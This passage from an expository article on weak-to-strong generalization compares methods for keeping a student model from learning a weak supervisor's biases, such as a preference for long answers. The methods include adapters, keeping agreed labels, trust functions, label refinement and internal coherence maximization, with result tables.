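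On average, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than prompting did. Versions that could weaken the adapter on some inputs kept more of both the wanted and the unwanted traits. The uncertainty was large, so Riché and colleagues don't claim a definite improvement over the best older methods.

The design resembles the frozen TinyBERT that Sanh and colleagues used to absorb a shortcut, and it has the same weakness. If the adapter learns part of the concept, the second update will tend to learn less of it. When Riché and colleagues used a model without instruction training, they first had to train it separately to follow instructions, or the adapter would have absorbed that ability along with the unwanted trait.

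### Keeping labels on which supervisors agree

If two supervisors make different mistakes, developers can keep only the labels on which they agree. Suppose each of two graders is unsure about a random 40% of answers and judges those by a cue, and the student can follow only one feature. The benefit depends on how their habits are related:

| Second grader's habit, if the first favours long answers | Labels on which they agree | Agreed labels that are right | Reading accuracy above which the student follows correctness |
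|---|---|---|---|
| Also favours long answers | 76% | 89% | 83% |
| Uses an unrelated cue | 68% | 94% | 67% |
| Favours short answers | 60% | 100% | 50% |

In the first row, the labels are much more accurate than a single grader's 80%, but the student must still read correctness exactly as well as before. Removing disagreements also removes many cases where a grader contradicted the length rule, so length also predicts the remaining labels better. If both graders were unsure about the *same* answers, they would agree on every label and the filter would remove nothing.

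In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used agreement between two weak models to select labels for multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations. Compared with selecting labels at random, this helped all three OLMo 2 students but hurt the three largest of the five Qwen3 students.

### Learning which labels to trust

Their own method trains a small network to predict whether the supervisor's answer is right from the supervisor's last-layer activations at the end of that answer. This network is trained on a different dataset that has true labels. It then scores the supervisor's labels on the new task, and the student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

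These results are for the largest student in each of five pairings of model family and task. All training sets within a row were the same size.

| Task | Supervisor → student | Random selection of labels | Most trusted labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | OLMo 2, 1B → 13B | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Multiple-choice questions | Qwen3, 0.6B → 14B | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
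| Competition mathematics | Qwen3, 1.7B → 8B | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo 2, 1B → 13B | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3, 0.6B → 14B | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

In the last row, trusted labels did better than true ones, mostly because of the puzzles the method selected. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%. The selected puzzles were easier than average, and some moves that the dataset counted as wrong were strong alternatives.

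The scores transferred well between sets of multiple-choice questions but became less reliable when the format changed, such as from multiple choice to chess. The method also needs the supervisor's activations, so in its current form it can't score a human supervisor's labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

Even a perfect filter wouldn't entirely remove a grader's habit. In the example with 1,000 answers, graders judged 400 by length and made 200 mistakes. If we drop those mistakes, length still agrees with 500 of the remaining 800 labels, or 62.5%, because the length rule gave the wrong answer in every dropped example. A student that judges correctness with 75% accuracy would now follow correctness. But if the graders had judged 800 answers by length, length would agree with 500 of the 600 correct labels, or 83%, and the same student would follow length.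 Correcting the wrong labels instead of dropping them would bring length's agreement with the labels back to 50% in both cases.

### Letting the student rewrite the labels

One way to correct a weak supervisor's labels is to have the student refine them before training on them, as in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024). In its theoretical model, training directly on the weak labels gives poor estimates, and refinement can greatly improve the labels. The paper also argues that a student should have to beat the same strong model given no weak supervision, since otherwise the weak labels may have taught it nothing useful.

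*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that both approaches are still biased. It models the data as a mixture of several hidden concepts and proposes learning those concepts from a source dataset with both true and weak labels. The true labels from the source establish what each concept should look like, so the weak labels on the new task are needed only to estimate how much of each concept is present. In theory this removes the bias, but only if the same concepts occur in both datasets and can be matched up.

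### Labels that predict one another

Developers can also do without the supervisor's labels altogether. *Internal coherence maximization*, from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, has a pretrained model search for a set of labels that fit together. The score of a set is

$$\alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - (\text{number of contradictions})$$

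The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others in its prompt. The second counts violations of simple rules, for example that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck.

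They then fine-tuned models on the resulting labels:

| Task | CCS probe | Internal coherence | Fine-tuning on other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
| Maths solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| Better of two replies (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label for each pair) |

In another task, people had to pick which of two blog posts was written by a man, and they were right only about 60% of the time. The internal coherence method reached 79.7% accuracy, almost the same as the 80.5% from true labels.

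The method fails when the concept isn't prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. Its labels were no better than chance, since nothing suggested that the sun mattered.

The search could also follow a more prominent feature than the intended one. The first term of the score resembles a codelength, because it is high when the model can easily predict the labels from one another. In the earlier example, length had a codelength of 122 bits and correctness 265, so a search for predictable labels might well sort answers by length. The rule that A and B can't each be better than the other wouldn't prevent this, since "longer than" also obeys it. The prompt names the intended concept, but Canavan and colleagues found that, with political statements, other unsupervised methods often followed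 a more prominent feature even when the prompt asked about correctness.

### What each remedy requires

| What developers need | Remedy | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled data from the task | Language modelling, internal coherence | The concept is more prominent than the cue, or becomes so |
| Unlabelled data from the task | Whitening | The cue has more variance than the concept, and the student can read the concept well |
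| A description or examples of the error | Removing a direction, inoculation prompts and adapters | The description or examples don't include much of the concept |
| True labels for the task | Last-layer retraining | The student has learned the concept, and the cue doesn't predict the trusted labels |
| True labels for a similar task | Trust functions | The supervisor's activations are available and show when it is wrong |
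| A second supervisor | Keeping agreed labels | The supervisors' habits differ |

Internal coherence and whitening need the least information, but they rely on opposite assumptions about which feature is more prominent. Developers who don't know which assumption holds can try both and compare the resulting students on a few hundred true labels.

Knowing the error also makes true labels more useful. For example, developers who suspect that their graders favour long answers can include many long wrong answers and short right ones in the trusted set.
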